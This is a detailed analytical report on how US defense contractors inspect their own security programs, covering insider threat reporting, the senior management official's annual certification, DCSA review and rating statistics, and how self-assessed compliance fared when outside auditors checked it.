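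Too much caution about reporting can be worse. A month before the Navy Yard shooting, Alexis told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. His employer withdrew his access for two days, then restored it without telling the government. A Navy investigation later found that company officials had dismissed the information as rumor and worried about his privacy. But they could have reported the account they had from the police without guessing at what it meant.

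A company can therefore set a high threshold for its own inquiries, but it must report adverse information even if it thinks the employee is almost certainly harmless.

### Testing the program in a self-inspection

An older edition of DCSA's self-inspection handbook included a question about whether the program could gather, integrate and report relevant information. *Gather, integrate, and report insider threat information* (2019), an article for contractors, reproduces the question and lists the evidence requested, which was an explanation of the process and the written procedures. A company could supply both without having handled a case.

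Inspectors still need to check the documents, and problems with insider threat training are among the most common deficiencies in government reviews. They should compare each employee's first training date with the date the employee first had access, and check which course the ITPSO took. DCSA accepts an older course from some ITPSOs, including those appointed before July 2025, but others need its new four-part curriculum or a company equivalent.

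| Requirement | What documents can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Which departments must send what to the ITPSO | Whether they send it |
| Senior official | Appointment, clearance and training | Whether other managers hand over records when asked |
| Awareness training | Who took it and when | Whether employees would report a friend |
| Activity monitoring | Log settings, and signatures on the reviews | Whether the reviewer would recognize a bad pattern |

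Tracing real events takes little work and fills some of these gaps. The inspector asks each department for everything in the past year that the plan says should have gone to the ITPSO, then looks for it in the ITPSO's files. At the engineering company with 120 cleared employees, the FSO is also the ITPSO, so the visiting FSO from another site does this. Human resources lists four disciplinary cases, and payroll lists three court orders to deduct debts from wages. The files contain all four disciplinary cases but none of the court orders, even though every document in the program was in order. The company had moved its payroll to an outside firm in the spring, and nobody told the firm about the plan. The visiting FSO adds the problem by hand as a fifth entry in the findings log.

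A tabletop exercise tests judgment as well as the flow of information. The inspector gives each department one fact from an invented case, like the engineer's, and sees whether anybody connects the facts and knows whom to call. In interviews, asking employees to name the person they would tell is more useful than asking whether they know the procedure.

The inspector can also plant a signal. With the SMO's written approval, an employee prints a harmless file labeled as part of another project, and the inspector measures how long the ITPSO takes to hear about it. Someone in the reporting chain has to know about the test, or a false report may reach the FBI. Even if the company catches all ten planted signals, it can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 26% of such signals (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a real insider would try harder to hide.

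Even a program that passes all these tests would miss some insiders. An engineer who copies only documents from their own project, during normal hours, is hard to distinguish from one doing their job. System administrators are a harder problem. The regulation limits access to the automated monitoring logs to "privileged users", which protects everyone else's privacy but may give access to the people best placed to alter the logs. A company can reduce this risk by sending a copy of the logs to a machine its administrators do not control.

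### Whether such programs catch insiders

There is little public evidence on how well contractors' insider threat programs work, and no one seems to have published their detection or false-alarm rates. If one employee in 10,000 were an insider, as in the invented example, only about one in 83 companies with 120 cleared staff would have an insider to catch. A company's clean record is therefore almost no evidence that its program works.

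The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade association, reports in a paper on effectiveness that many organizations struggle to develop metrics that show the value of their insider threat programs. The paper also cites a 2019 survey by Henderson and Cavalancia, which found that organizations often struggle to turn data on user activity into an early response.

Government audits don't show how many insiders go unnoticed either. In an April report on DCSA's oversight, Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), listed insider threats among the dangers to industry. It noted that in 2023 DCSA identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information or technology from companies. But that count covers only the attempts DCSA learned of, whether or not they involved an insider.

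The National Insider Threat Task Force assesses agencies' programs. The 2012 policy gave agencies 180 days to establish a program, but in 2018 the task force acknowledged that many were still working to meet the minimum standards in full. That year it published the *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018), a voluntary guide for going further. According to the news site MeriTalk, the framework covers 19 elements, and the task force was working with about 90 agencies. The framework describes what a capable program has, such as trained staff and good access to data. A program with more of these elements should do better, but the framework does not measure how many insiders a program would catch.

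The framework does not directly apply to contractors. DCSA says on its *Insider Threat* page that it plans to evaluate the maturity of contractors' programs under five headings and explain the method in a new letter. The May 2026 letter lists the framework as a resource but sets only minimum standards, so a contractor still passes if its program has the required parts.

Insider threat programs may do more good by catching ordinary mistakes than by looking for malicious insiders. MeriTalk reported that inadvertent errors account for more than two-thirds of insider incidents. Training and log reviews can catch a misdirected file without anyone having to detect a hidden motive. In 2016 DSS told contractors to look for patterns of carelessness, even where no single incident was serious enough to report.

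The known cases at contractors are mostly failures, because companies and the government seldom publicize an insider they stopped early. Snowden took his documents before contractors had to have programs. So did Harold Martin, who took home classified material for about twenty years. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, three months before the deadline for contractors' insider threat plans. He had worked for at least seven contractors, so even a good program at one of them would have detected only part of the pattern.

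Reality Winner's case came after the deadline. In May 2017 Winner, an employee of Pluribus International at a National Security Agency site in Georgia, printed a secret report on Russian election interference and mailed it to a news outlet. The agency learned of the leak when the outlet asked about the document. An audit then showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed the outlet from a work computer. The FBI arrested her within days. The logs made her easy to identify, but nobody had acted on them before the outlet's inquiry.

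## Reporting, correcting and signing the annual certification

The engineering company with 120 cleared employees finished its February 2027 inspection with five findings. Before the SMO can sign, the FSO has to write them up, fix them, and work out whether any is too urgent to wait for the report.

### The formal report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* section requires a formal report that describes the self-inspection, its findings, and how the contractor resolved any issues, but it sets no format or length. DCSA's *NISS Overview* (2020), a guide to the online system where contractors file their certifications, also tells them to describe their methods. This is sensible, because "no marking errors" means little unless the reader knows how many documents the inspector read (say, 48 out of 400) and how the inspector chose them.

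A completed copy of the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* supplies much of the report. The FSO still needs to add a page or two on who inspected what, when, and what they left out.

Entries in the findings log should also give causes. "Unapproved printer found and removed" would satisfy the regulation, but it doesn't explain how someone connected the printer to a classified system in November without anyone noticing until February. A better entry would record who connected it, why routine checks missed it, and what the company has changed.

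The company must keep each report until after DCSA's next security review, so it may have several years of reports on file. A reviewer who visits in September 2029 can ask for the reports from 2027, 2028 and 2029, and see whether a fault the company called resolved in 2027 came back in 2028. The company may discard all three after the review, but a future FSO would then find it harder to tell whether a problem is new.

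### What the government learns at once

DCSA receives the certification every year but normally sees the report only when it visits. A company with no findings and a company with forty can file the same certification, so it is little use to DCSA in deciding which companies to visit first. But an FSO can write frankly about an embarrassing fault without having to send the report to the government immediately.

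A company must report some findings without waiting for a visit. When it learns of a security violation involving classified information, it must immediately begin a preliminary inquiry. If the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the company must "promptly" send its CSA an initial report. The Code of Federal Regulations does not define "promptly", but each CSA may issue its own guidance on timing.

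A compromise is any unauthorized disclosure of classified information. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. Showing a classified document to a cleared colleague who has no need to know its contents can therefore be a compromise.

The FSO at the engineering company goes through the five findings with this in mind:

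| Finding | Correction | What would require a prompt report |
|---|---|---|
| Three employees kept their access after a contract ended | Remove the access | One of them read the contract's files afterwards |
| One engineer's 25 documents cite a replaced classification guide | Review and re-mark all 25 | The new guide sets a higher level, and a document went to someone without the right clearance |
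| An employee filled in end-of-day sheets without looking at the safes | Retrain him and move the sheets next to the safes | Someone may have reached an open safe |
| A second printer was attached to the classified system | Disconnect it and secure it until the ISSM has examined it | It stored classified pages and left the room, or someone connected it to another network |
| Three court orders to deduct debts from wages never reached the ITPSO | Give the payroll firm written instructions | Nothing more, because the orders are already adverse information |

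The FSO should report the three employees' debts to DCSA immediately. The other findings can stay in the formal report if the FSO rules out the possibility in the last column, for example by checking whether any of the three employees opened the old contract's files after the autumn.

The contractor thus has considerable discretion. If its inquiry rules out even a suspected compromise, the rule on lost and compromised information does not require an initial report, and DCSA may hear of the incident only at its next visit. The Defense Security Service's *Self-Inspections* (2009), an older checklist, addressed this by calling for details of every loss, compromise or suspected compromise and of incidents the company had judged "no compromise", specifically including any cases it had not reported.

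When there is a compromise, the company must follow its initial report with a final one after investigating. In the final report, it must name the people mainly responsible, list any earlier incidents they caused, and give specific reasons for its conclusion. It must also state whether they acted deliberately, negligently, or as part of a pattern of carelessness. Contractors must track violations by cleared employees and discipline them on a graduated scale, so the employee with the check sheets will probably get a recorded warning even if every safe was locked.

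The company has to report other events whether or not an inspection is under way. The company must tell DCSA immediately about a cyber incident on an approved classified system, and as soon as possible about an emergency that leaves it unable to protect its material. It must also report changes in its ownership, KMP or storage capability. Inspections sometimes find something the company should already have reported, such as the departure of a director who left in the summer and is still on the KMP list.

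### What the SMO certifies

The certification contains four statements. The table shows how each could be false at the engineering company.

| The SMO certifies that | This would be false if |
|---|---|
| A self-inspection has been conducted | The FSO had copied last year's answers into a new file |
| Other KMP have been briefed on the results | The finance director, who is on the KMP list, missed the briefing and nobody followed up |
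| Appropriate corrective actions have been taken | The FSO had marked the payroll problem "Closed" without contacting the payroll firm |
| Management fully supports the security program "in the manner as described in the certification" | The certification described a part-time assistant for the FSO, but the SMO had refused to pay for one |

The SMO does not certify that the facility complies with the NISPOM. If the company's sample missed a few documents with marking errors, the SMO could truthfully make all four statements even though those errors remained uncorrected.

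The SMO doesn't expressly certify that the inspection was sound, either. But the regulation sets minimum requirements for a self-inspection, so one could reasonably argue that a twenty-minute walk around the building doesn't count as one. The regulation doesn't specify how inadequate an inspection must be to make the SMO's statement false.

The briefing has to reach everyone else on the KMP list, who may not all be senior managers. For example, the list can include a majority owner who takes no part in daily business. DCSA's 2020 filing guide predates this requirement and tells contractors to brief "senior management", so an FSO who followed it today could brief every vice president and still miss the owner. Some KMP have formally agreed to be excluded from classified information but remain on the list, so the FSO should prepare an unclassified version of the briefing.

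The statement on corrective actions is in the past tense, which is a problem when a repair takes months. If the alarmed room needed a new sensor that wouldn't arrive until June, an SMO who signed in March could not say that the company had installed it. The SMO could say that the company had moved the documents to another approved room in the meantime, and this might well count as "appropriate". Mentioning the unfinished repair in the certification would be safest.

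The phrase about how management supports the security program is newer than the rest. The earlier wording, quoted in DCSA's *Voice of Industry (VOI) Newsletter* (2019), was only that management "fully supports the security program at the cleared facility". Such a general statement is hard to disprove. The current wording seems to call for a description of the support, which can be checked against the company's records if it covers staff, money or meetings.

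### An older form that vouched for more

Defense contractors' executives have also signed a different statement, which vouched for an attached checklist as "true and correct to the best of my knowledge". It appears in the Defense Security Service's *Self-Inspection Certification*, an archived form letter that probably predates the 2016 requirement to certify, since it cites the self-inspection rule by an older paragraph number.

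| | Archived form | Current regulation |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection took place | Yes, with its dates and the inspectors' names | Yes |
| The recorded results are accurate | Yes, to the best of the signer's knowledge | No |
| Other managers know the results | No | Yes |
| The company has corrected the problems | No | Yes |
| Management supports the program | No | Yes |
| Warning about false statements | Yes | No |

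The attached 2009 checklist gave the government far more to verify. Contractors had to report the number of Secret documents on site, the names of people who had hand-carried classified material, and the details of any computer system used for classified work without approval. A reviewer could compare these answers with what was in the building. Under the older letter, however, an executive could have accurately described a serious problem without doing anything about it.

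An SMO could combine the two by adding a sentence to the current certification to vouch for the formal report's accuracy. This would add little work for a careful company and make it riskier for an SMO to sign without reading the report.

### Who may sign

The SMO must have ultimate authority over the facility and be an employee responsible for the organization's policy and strategy. In many companies this is presumably the chief executive or the owner. The FSO can carry out the inspection, draft the certification and file it, but the SMO can't delegate accountability for the facility. A practical reason is that an FSO who certified that management fully supports the program would be vouching for the conduct of a superior who controls the FSO's budget.

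A parent company and its subsidiary go through clearance separately, and each cleared entity needs its own SMO. The parent's chief executive therefore can't sign for a cleared subsidiary just because the parent owns it. The same person could presumably be SMO of both, but only if they were also an employee of the subsidiary with ultimate authority over its operations.

Branch offices are less straightforward, because a branch is another location of the same legal company. A branch manager may run the site without any say in company policy, and so may not meet the definition of an SMO. The chief executive might then have to be the SMO for several branches and certify for each one. A corporate family may share one ITPSO if each cleared entity appoints that person separately, but the regulation has no similar provision for SMOs.

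A change of chief executive can also leave a company with an SMO who doesn't yet have a clearance. The company can temporarily exclude the new SMO from classified information while the government decides whether to grant one, if a cleared employee can carry out the SMO's duties under the program, which presumably include the certification. An FSO or ITPSO can't be temporarily excluded, so those positions always need someone with a clearance.

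### Before signing

An SMO who isn't a security specialist can still learn a lot in an hour with the right papers. It makes sense to ask for:

- the full report, including the size of each sample and anything the inspectors skipped
- proof of each correction, such as the written instructions to the payroll firm
- last year's report, to see which findings have come back
- a list of everything the company reported to DCSA or the FBI during the year, and of incidents it decided not to report
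- the KMP list, with the date on which each person received the briefing
- any requests for security staff, equipment or training that management refused or postponed

The SMO should also talk to whoever inspected the FSO's own work, which at the engineering company is the visiting FSO. The local FSO, who is also the ITPSO, might be tempted to describe the missing court orders as a misunderstanding with a supplier.

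Refused requests are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a list of findings. If the SMO turned down the FSO's request for a new alarm to fix a fault, and the company did nothing else about the fault, the SMO can't honestly certify either the corrective action or management's full support, even though the SMO may have had good reasons to refuse the alarm.

### Filing the certification

Contractors under DCSA file the annual certification through the National Industrial Security System (NISS), the agency's online record of facility clearances. A member of the security staff submits it through a link on the NISS home page. The company and DCSA can look up past submissions in the facility's profile.

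The FSO usually has the NISS account, so the FSO may be the one who submits the SMO's certification. A careful FSO will have the SMO sign a copy before filing and keep the signed copy with the report. Otherwise, if DCSA later questions the certification, the SMO could say the FSO sent it without permission.

According to the 2020 guide, the system deletes accounts after 45 days without activity. An FSO who logs in only once a year to file the certification would therefore have to reapply for access and wait for DCSA's local representative to approve it, which could delay a filing left until December.

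The FSO can also use NISS to message the representative about a security violation. The messages are encrypted, but the system accepts only unclassified information, so a report that reveals the classified contents of a lost document must be sent another way.

### If the certification is missing or false

In the 2019 newsletter, DCSA warned that it may cite a facility for a vulnerability if the facility fails to meet the self-inspection requirements, which include the certification. Such a citation can contribute to a lower rating at the facility's security review.

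DCSA can go further and invalidate the facility clearance, although the company can continue its existing classified contracts if its government customers agree. It can also revoke the clearance of a company that cannot comply with the security rules. One late certification would hardly prove that a company cannot comply, but several years without a self-inspection might.

A false certification can be a crime. The archived Defense Security Service form included a warning that, under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, willfully making a false official statement or concealing a material fact is a felony punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both. The law applies to statements on matters within the executive branch's jurisdiction, so it covers a certification to DCSA even if the text includes no warning. A company that misstates its security while billing the government may also face a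 civil case under the False Claims Act.

If the FSO told the SMO that the payroll firm had its instructions, and the SMO believed it, the SMO's statement would be false but not "willfully" so. An FSO who knew the claim was false might be liable instead. The criminal law alone therefore gives an SMO some reason not to ask too many questions. But the SMO also has a duty to stay fully informed, so an SMO who avoids bad news may escape prosecution and still break the rules.

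The four statements also differ in how easy they would be to prosecute if false. Investigators can establish whether a briefing took place by asking the people who should have been there. It would be much harder to prove that an SMO knew a corrective action wasn't "appropriate", or that management's support was less than full.

Even without a prosecution, a company could lose its clearance over a knowingly false certification. The false statement would damage the record of integrity that the company needs to stay eligible, even if its security was sound. It would also be adverse information about the SMO, whose personal clearance the company depends on. The company would have to report this information to DCSA, and the FSO, whom the SMO appointed, would normally make the report. An FSO who is afraid to report through the company can call a government hotline.

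## What government reviews show about self-inspections

When DCSA reviewers visit a company, they can compare its self-inspection report with what they observe, and they often find the report inadequate. Problems with self-inspections were the third most common deficiency in DCSA's reviews in the fiscal year ending September 2025, yet more than 99% of those reviews ended in a passing rating.

### How self-inspections fail

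In March 2026 DCSA named four faults: the self-inspection is missing or late, it is incomplete, there is no formal report, or management does not support it.

A missing or late inspection is the easiest problem to spot, because the reviewer can compare the dates on the company's reports with the dates of its certifications. If the company filed a certification in December 2025 but has no report from that year, the SMO may have certified an inspection that never took place, which is far more serious than a late one.

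An incomplete inspection is harder to spot. A reviewer can easily see that a company with a classified network skipped the questions on information systems, but not that the FSO answered them all from memory. Reviewers have an advantage because they don't have to work through the rules one at a time. DCSA says its staff go through a company's internal processes with its employees over the whole life of a classified deliverable. At the engineering company, a reviewer who followed one classified report from first draft to printing might well have found the unapproved printer, even without a list of the system's components.

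Some companies carry out the inspection but never write it up, or keep only a ticked checklist. The reviewer then has to rely on the FSO's memory of what the inspector looked at. Security at these companies may be good, but the SMO signed the certification without a written account of the results.

A reviewer can judge management's support by asking the SMO what the last self-inspection found. An SMO who can't name a single finding probably didn't listen closely to the briefing. Support also looks weak when the same finding appears in three successive reports, each time with a note that the FSO is waiting for money.

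GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports what reviewers said in 12 focus groups, which GAO held in April and May 2025 with 80 DCSA staff, about a quarter of the agency's regional workforce. In six of the groups, participants said that inadequate self-inspections generally point to security problems. Several complained of "pencil whipped" inspections, in which somebody fills in the form without doing the work. One described reports that listed no problems at facilities too large and complex to have none. Another also blamed inexperienced inspectors.

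The count of six groups out of 12 is a minimum, because the subject may not have come up in the others. But the group discussions don't measure how common pencil whipping is, and reviewers may remember the worst cases best. The most useful remark was that reviewers typically find problems with the subjects a company covers poorly in its self-inspection. If so, a self-inspection report can help DCSA decide where to look even when its findings are unreliable.

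Participants in six groups also said that many insider threat programs don't work well. When a reviewer asked a company of five people about its program, they replied, "we look at each other and that's it".

### Why almost every facility passes

DCSA gives each facility one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Of the 4,652 reviews it rated in fiscal 2025, only 41 (about 0.9%) ended below satisfactory. (GAO reports 4,634 completed reviews for that year. The totals may differ because DCSA produced them on different dates.) In fiscal 2023, 99% of companies achieved at least a satisfactory rating in 3,632 reviews, according to a DCSA official quoted by DVIDS, the US military's news service. DCSA doesn't seem to have published final figures for fiscal 2026.

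One explanation is that most contractors' security programs are sound. This is plausible because companies must meet the government's conditions to get a clearance, and they can lose their classified business if they lose the clearance. Many also get help between reviews. One DCSA employee told GAO about monthly conversations with larger companies.

The other explanation is that facilities seldom fail the rating. A facility can pass with vulnerabilities, which in this program are rule violations that someone could exploit to reach classified information. According to GAO, a company rated satisfactory or better has 15 days to respond in writing to any vulnerabilities the reviewers cite.

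In September 2025, 1,032 vulnerabilities found in reviews were still open. Companies had already fixed others, so reviewers must have found many more over the year. About 310 of the open ones were less than a month old. If that month was typical, reviewers found at least 3,700 in the year, or roughly four for every five reviews. (It may not have been typical, since field offices might hurry to finish their annual plans in September.) Even if each of the 41 facilities that failed had 20 vulnerabilities, they would account for only 820 of the 3,700, so most of the rest must have been at facilities that passed.

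DCSA also has a practical reason to avoid low ratings. It is supposed to return for a compliance review within 30 days of an unsatisfactory rating and within 120 days of a marginal one, and it is already short of reviewers. There is no direct evidence that this affects the ratings.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A satisfactory rating suggests that a company has a working security program with few serious faults, but not that it follows all the rules. It is also weak evidence of a good self-inspection. Self-inspection problems were common and only 41 facilities failed, so most companies with a poor self-inspection almost certainly passed.

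The types of vulnerability are more informative:

| Subject | Open vulnerabilities, September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 231 | 22% |
| Security training and briefings | 204 | 20% |
| Employees' access to classified information | 162 | 16% |
| Reporting to the government | 137 | 13% |
| Information system security | 111 | 11% |
| Everything else | 187 | 18% |

DCSA groups vulnerabilities by area of the regulation. The largest group is procedures, which probably includes self-inspection faults because the self-inspection rules are in that section. Training and access vulnerabilities together make up more than a third of the total. An FSO can often check both areas completely by comparing two lists, as the engineering company did for its clearance records. Some of these faults may have arisen after the company's last self-inspection, but if many were older, companies are missing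 problems that are among the easiest to find.

DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. These are incidents that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information, and contractors reported most of them. Nearly 60% were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026). By September, DCSA and the contractors had closed 576 of the violations, after an average of about 67 days.

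Contractors therefore report their own failures at least some of the time. But a data spill is harder to conceal than a skipped inspection. If an employee emails a classified drawing to six colleagues, all six know about it and the mail server has a copy. The colleagues will also probably notice the spill the same day, rather than at the next self-inspection. The 815 violations amount to about one for every 15 cleared facilities, but nobody knows how many more went unreported.

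### How often reviewers come

At 4,634 reviews a year, DCSA reaches each of its roughly 12,500 facilities every 2.7 years on average. Department of Defense guidance sets a baseline of 12 months between reviews for facilities that hold classified material or operate under measures to limit foreign control, and 18 months for the rest. About a third of facilities are in the 12-month group, so the average interval should be about 16 months. The actual average is twice as long, so a typical company signs two or three certifications between visits.

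Published percentages for this shortfall measure different things. In a June 2023 request for more staff, DCSA's director wrote that the agency had the resources to oversee only 25–30% of the cleared industrial base. That fits the 3,618 reviews it completed in fiscal 2023, which covered 29% of its facilities. But DCSA counted only 9,611 facilities as due for a review that year, so it completed 38% of the reviews the guidance required. GAO's website still says DCSA conducts less than 40% of its required inspections. If the number due has stayed the same, the share completed rose to about 48% in fiscal 2025.

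The improvement came mostly from more reviews per person. DCSA's industrial security field staff grew from 294 to 329 over those two years, while reviews per person rose from about 12 to 14. Reviewers may have become more efficient or done shorter reviews.

DCSA has also long been unable to review most cleared facilities in a given year. In 2018 HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that DCSA's predecessor had told Congress it was unable to review about 60% of them. GAO's *Protecting Classified Information*, the 2018 audit behind that story, recommended that the agency work out how to collaborate with others, and with what resources, as it tried a new approach to oversight. The agency did so, and GAO considers the recommendation addressed, but about 63% of facilities still went without a review in fiscal 2025.

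The most ambitious option in DCSA's 2023 request would have added 436 people, more than doubling its field staff. By September 2025, the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security had not adopted any of the options. Its officials told GAO they lacked the data or requirements to act.

Waits also vary widely around the 2.7-year average, because DCSA chooses facilities partly by risk. Its Safeguard tool scores each facility on 17 indicators, and its reviewers give priority to companies with critical technologies. DCSA has to choose, because reviewing every facility in the 12-month group on time would leave fewer than 500 reviews a year for more than 8,000 others, and each of those would wait about 18 years.

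### What DCSA finds when a review is late

DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. The officials were not talking about self-inspections, but this is probably the most telling public figure about them, because companies had to inspect themselves every year while they waited. If the companies had found and fixed their vulnerabilities, officials should not have found many more in late reviews than in those done on time.

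A simple model shows what the figure could mean. Suppose new faults appear at a steady rate, a government review clears all of them, and each annual self-inspection fixes a fraction *c* of those present. Reviewers who return after one year find one year's worth of faults. If they return after two, they find the second year's faults plus the fraction (1 − *c*) of the first year's that the self-inspection missed. The delay therefore multiplies the number of faults found by 2 − *c*.

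| | Review on time | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inspections fix every fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They fix 80% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| They fix 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| They fix none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| DCSA's figure, if each year adds the same amount | 1 | 1.5–2.5 | 2–4 |
| DCSA's figure, if it compounds | 1 | 1.5–2.5 | 2.25–6.25 |

In this model, the bottom of DCSA's range implies that self-inspections fix half the faults, and the middle implies that they fix none. The result is even less favorable to self-inspections at facilities on an 18-month schedule, because a year's delay would multiply the faults by only about 1.7 if self-inspections did nothing.

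The top of the range, 2.5, doesn't fit the model. If faults accumulate steadily, they can at most double when a yearly review comes a year late, even if self-inspections are useless. A figure of 2.5 would mean that new faults appear faster the longer a contractor goes without a review. This could happen if a good FSO leaves and an untrained successor lets several parts of the program slip at once. One DCSA employee told GAO that a really great program can collapse within a year when the security staff change.

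DCSA officials also said that risk compounds over time, but GAO doesn't give figures for delays of two or three years that would show whether the number of vulnerabilities does too. If vulnerabilities multiplied by 2.5 each year, there would be almost 16 times as many after three years, compared with 5.5 times as many if the same number were added each year. Facilities probably can't keep compounding for long, because they have a limited number of safes, systems and employees. Both calculations assume that "1.5 times more" strictly means 2.5 times as many, but it could mean 1.5 times as many.

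If faults do appear faster over time, self-inspections may work better than the table suggests. For example, if faults appeared twice as fast in the second year and self-inspections fixed 80% of faults, a review that came a year late would still find 2.2 times as many as one done on time. We therefore can't use the figure to work out what share of faults self-inspections fix.

How DCSA chooses which facilities to review could also bias the figure in either direction. It tends to defer reviews of facilities that hold nothing classified. These have fewer rules to follow, so comparing them with facilities that do hold classified material would make delay look less harmful than it is. But reviewers may also visit a neglected company because something has gone wrong there, such as a recent violation, which would make delay look more harmful than it is.

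Timing could also have exaggerated the effect. DCSA completed only 49 reviews in fiscal 2021 because of the pandemic, and 2,775 the year after, so many of the long gaps probably fell in a period when the pandemic also disrupted companies' own routines. The new regulation took effect in the same period, so a company that DCSA reviewed in 2019 and again in 2022 had to meet requirements at the second review that didn't exist at the first.

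DCSA also had an interest in the result because it was asking for more reviewers, and GAO reports the figure without saying how many facilities it is based on or how DCSA chose them. Still, participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups independently said that long gaps between reviews increase the risk of non-compliance and vulnerabilities. Delay seems likely to do harm that self-inspections don't fully make up for, but the exact multiple deserves little confidence.

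A better test would compare the self-inspection report with the reviewers' findings at the same facility. GAO did not do this, and it cites no study that did. Reviewers could record whether each vulnerability they find existed at the last self-inspection. For example, suppose a company inspected itself in June and reviewers found in October that an employee had missed a training deadline. If the deadline was in March, the company missed the problem in its self-inspection, but if it was in August, there was nothing yet to find. Counting the reviewers' findings would not work, because a company that inspects itself well will have fixed its faults before they arrive.

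DCSA has much of the information it would need, since its reviewers can read the company's report and they write down their own findings. It could choose a few hundred facilities at random each year to avoid the bias from choosing them by risk. These would be less than a tenth of the reviews it does now.

### Letting contractors do more of the checking

Despite these doubts, the government has recently given contractors more responsibility. Since January 2026, companies with DCSA's permission have been able to approve their own open storage areas, which are rooms secure enough for classified material to be left unattended outside a safe. According to the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), contractors had this authority years ago but lost it. Christopher Stolkey, an industry member of the program's advisory committee, told the meeting that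 initial reports were "very positive".

Those reports came from those who benefit, after about two months. They are probably better evidence of speed and convenience than of whether companies are approving the right rooms. If a company wrongly approves a room halfway between two reviews that are 2.7 years apart, a reviewer might not see the mistake for 16 months. DCSA may well visit sooner, since these facilities hold classified material.

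Even so, a storage room is one of the safer things to leave contractors to check, because a reviewer can later measure its walls, locks and alarms against the same standard the company used. It is much harder to check afterwards whether employees locked the safes every evening last year.

DCSA has also started a pilot called Operation Torch, which GAO describes as a proposal to hand more of the tasks in security reviews to "contractor personnel". This could mean either the companies under review or people DCSA hires to help it. The agency already relies on such hired staff at its National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center (NAESOC), which oversees about 5,000 facilities that hold nothing classified. In June 2025 NAESOC had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors. Hired reviewers would still be outsiders to the company, but if the company did part of the government review, it would be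 checking itself there as well as in its self-inspection.

DCSA planned to assess the pilot in the summer of 2026 but does not seem to have published the outcome. In an August update on its recommendations, GAO reported that an independent analysis had validated NAESOC's processes, but did not mention Operation Torch.

Remote reviews also make DCSA more dependent on what companies choose to show it. A NAESOC task force aimed to complete 800 to 1,200 of them in fiscal 2026, up from about 100 the year before. At 1,000 a year, reviewing NAESOC's 5,000 facilities would take five years, compared with 50 at the old rate. For a company that has gone years without any review, a remote one is a clear improvement.

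But a remote reviewer who reads a visitor log can't see whether the receptionist uses it. In eight of the 12 focus groups, participants said in-person visits are critical for finding non-compliance, and one estimated that 90% of the deviations they find come from visits. All 12 groups criticized NAESOC. One participant said every NAESOC facility the regional staff looked at was "a mess", although regional staff may mainly see the facilities that are in trouble.

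The department is also reconsidering how often reviews should take place. One of its manuals sets the intervals at 12 and 18 months, and in March 2026 the department was preparing to circulate a revised version for a month of internal review, according to the National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Officials had told GAO that they might lengthen the intervals for some facilities, such as those without classified material, and give the military departments more of the work. As of August 2026, the department had not completed the new intervals but planned to do so by the end of September 2027.

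Longer intervals between required reviews could make DCSA's record look much better without any more visits. If the manual required a review of every facility every three years, about 4,200 would be due each year, and DCSA already does more than that. The change would give companies a more realistic idea of when to expect a reviewer. It would also formally accept that a company may certify its own inspections three times before the government checks them.

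## How signed self-assessments fared when outsiders checked them

DCSA doesn't seem to have compared companies' self-inspection reports with what its reviewers find at the same facilities, but outsiders have made similar comparisons in other fields. The closest parallel is the protection of unclassified defense data, because it involves the same industry and customer. Health care providers and listed companies also assess themselves under federal law. In all three fields, outsiders have found serious problems that the organizations had missed or kept quiet about. It is harder to say how common such problems are, because few of the outsiders selected organizations at random.

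### Unclassified defense data

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or policy requires or permits agencies to protect, which might include an engineering drawing of a missile part. Defense contracts that involve CUI include clause DFARS 252.204-7012 of the Department of Defense's purchasing rules. The clause requires a contractor that keeps CUI on its own network to implement NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The contractor must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and any outside cloud service it uses for CUI must meet a federal security baseline.

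The clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement the list. It didn't require an executive to sign a separate statement about security. A company promised to comply by signing the contract, and the department generally accepted that promise without checking.

The Secretary of Defense then asked for a department-wide check of how contractors protected controlled unclassified information (CUI). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defense contracts worth at least $1 million. Auditors dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or involved no CUI, or whose CUI was on government networks. They found deficiencies at the remaining nine, including logins that required only a password, known software flaws left unfixed, and unprotected CUI on removable drives.

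The auditors didn't use a statistical sample, so the audit gives no failure rate for the industry. If they had drawn the nine contractors at random, they could have been 95% confident that at least 72% of such contractors had deficiencies, because all nine did (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). "Deficiency" also covers a wide range of faults. One contractor's correction was to cut a lockout period from 60 minutes to 30, which is much less serious than fixing a flaw that lets an attacker in.

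The audit may reflect worse on the department than on the contractors. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before or after awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a company that broke its promise was unlikely to be challenged. When the DoD Office of Inspector General published the audit, 25 of its 49 recommendations were unresolved because officials had not answered or fully addressed them. The chief information officer's staff rejected a proposal to require passwords of at least 15 characters, arguing that the federal rules on CUI prohibited such a requirement.

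The auditors also found a spill of classified information, which falls under the NISPOM. The information had reached a contractor's internal network, a commercial cloud service and a webmail system. Neither the contractor nor its customer, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, promptly reported and addressed the spill, and some of the information stayed unprotected for almost two years. DCSA's count of security violations can't include a case like this until someone reports it.

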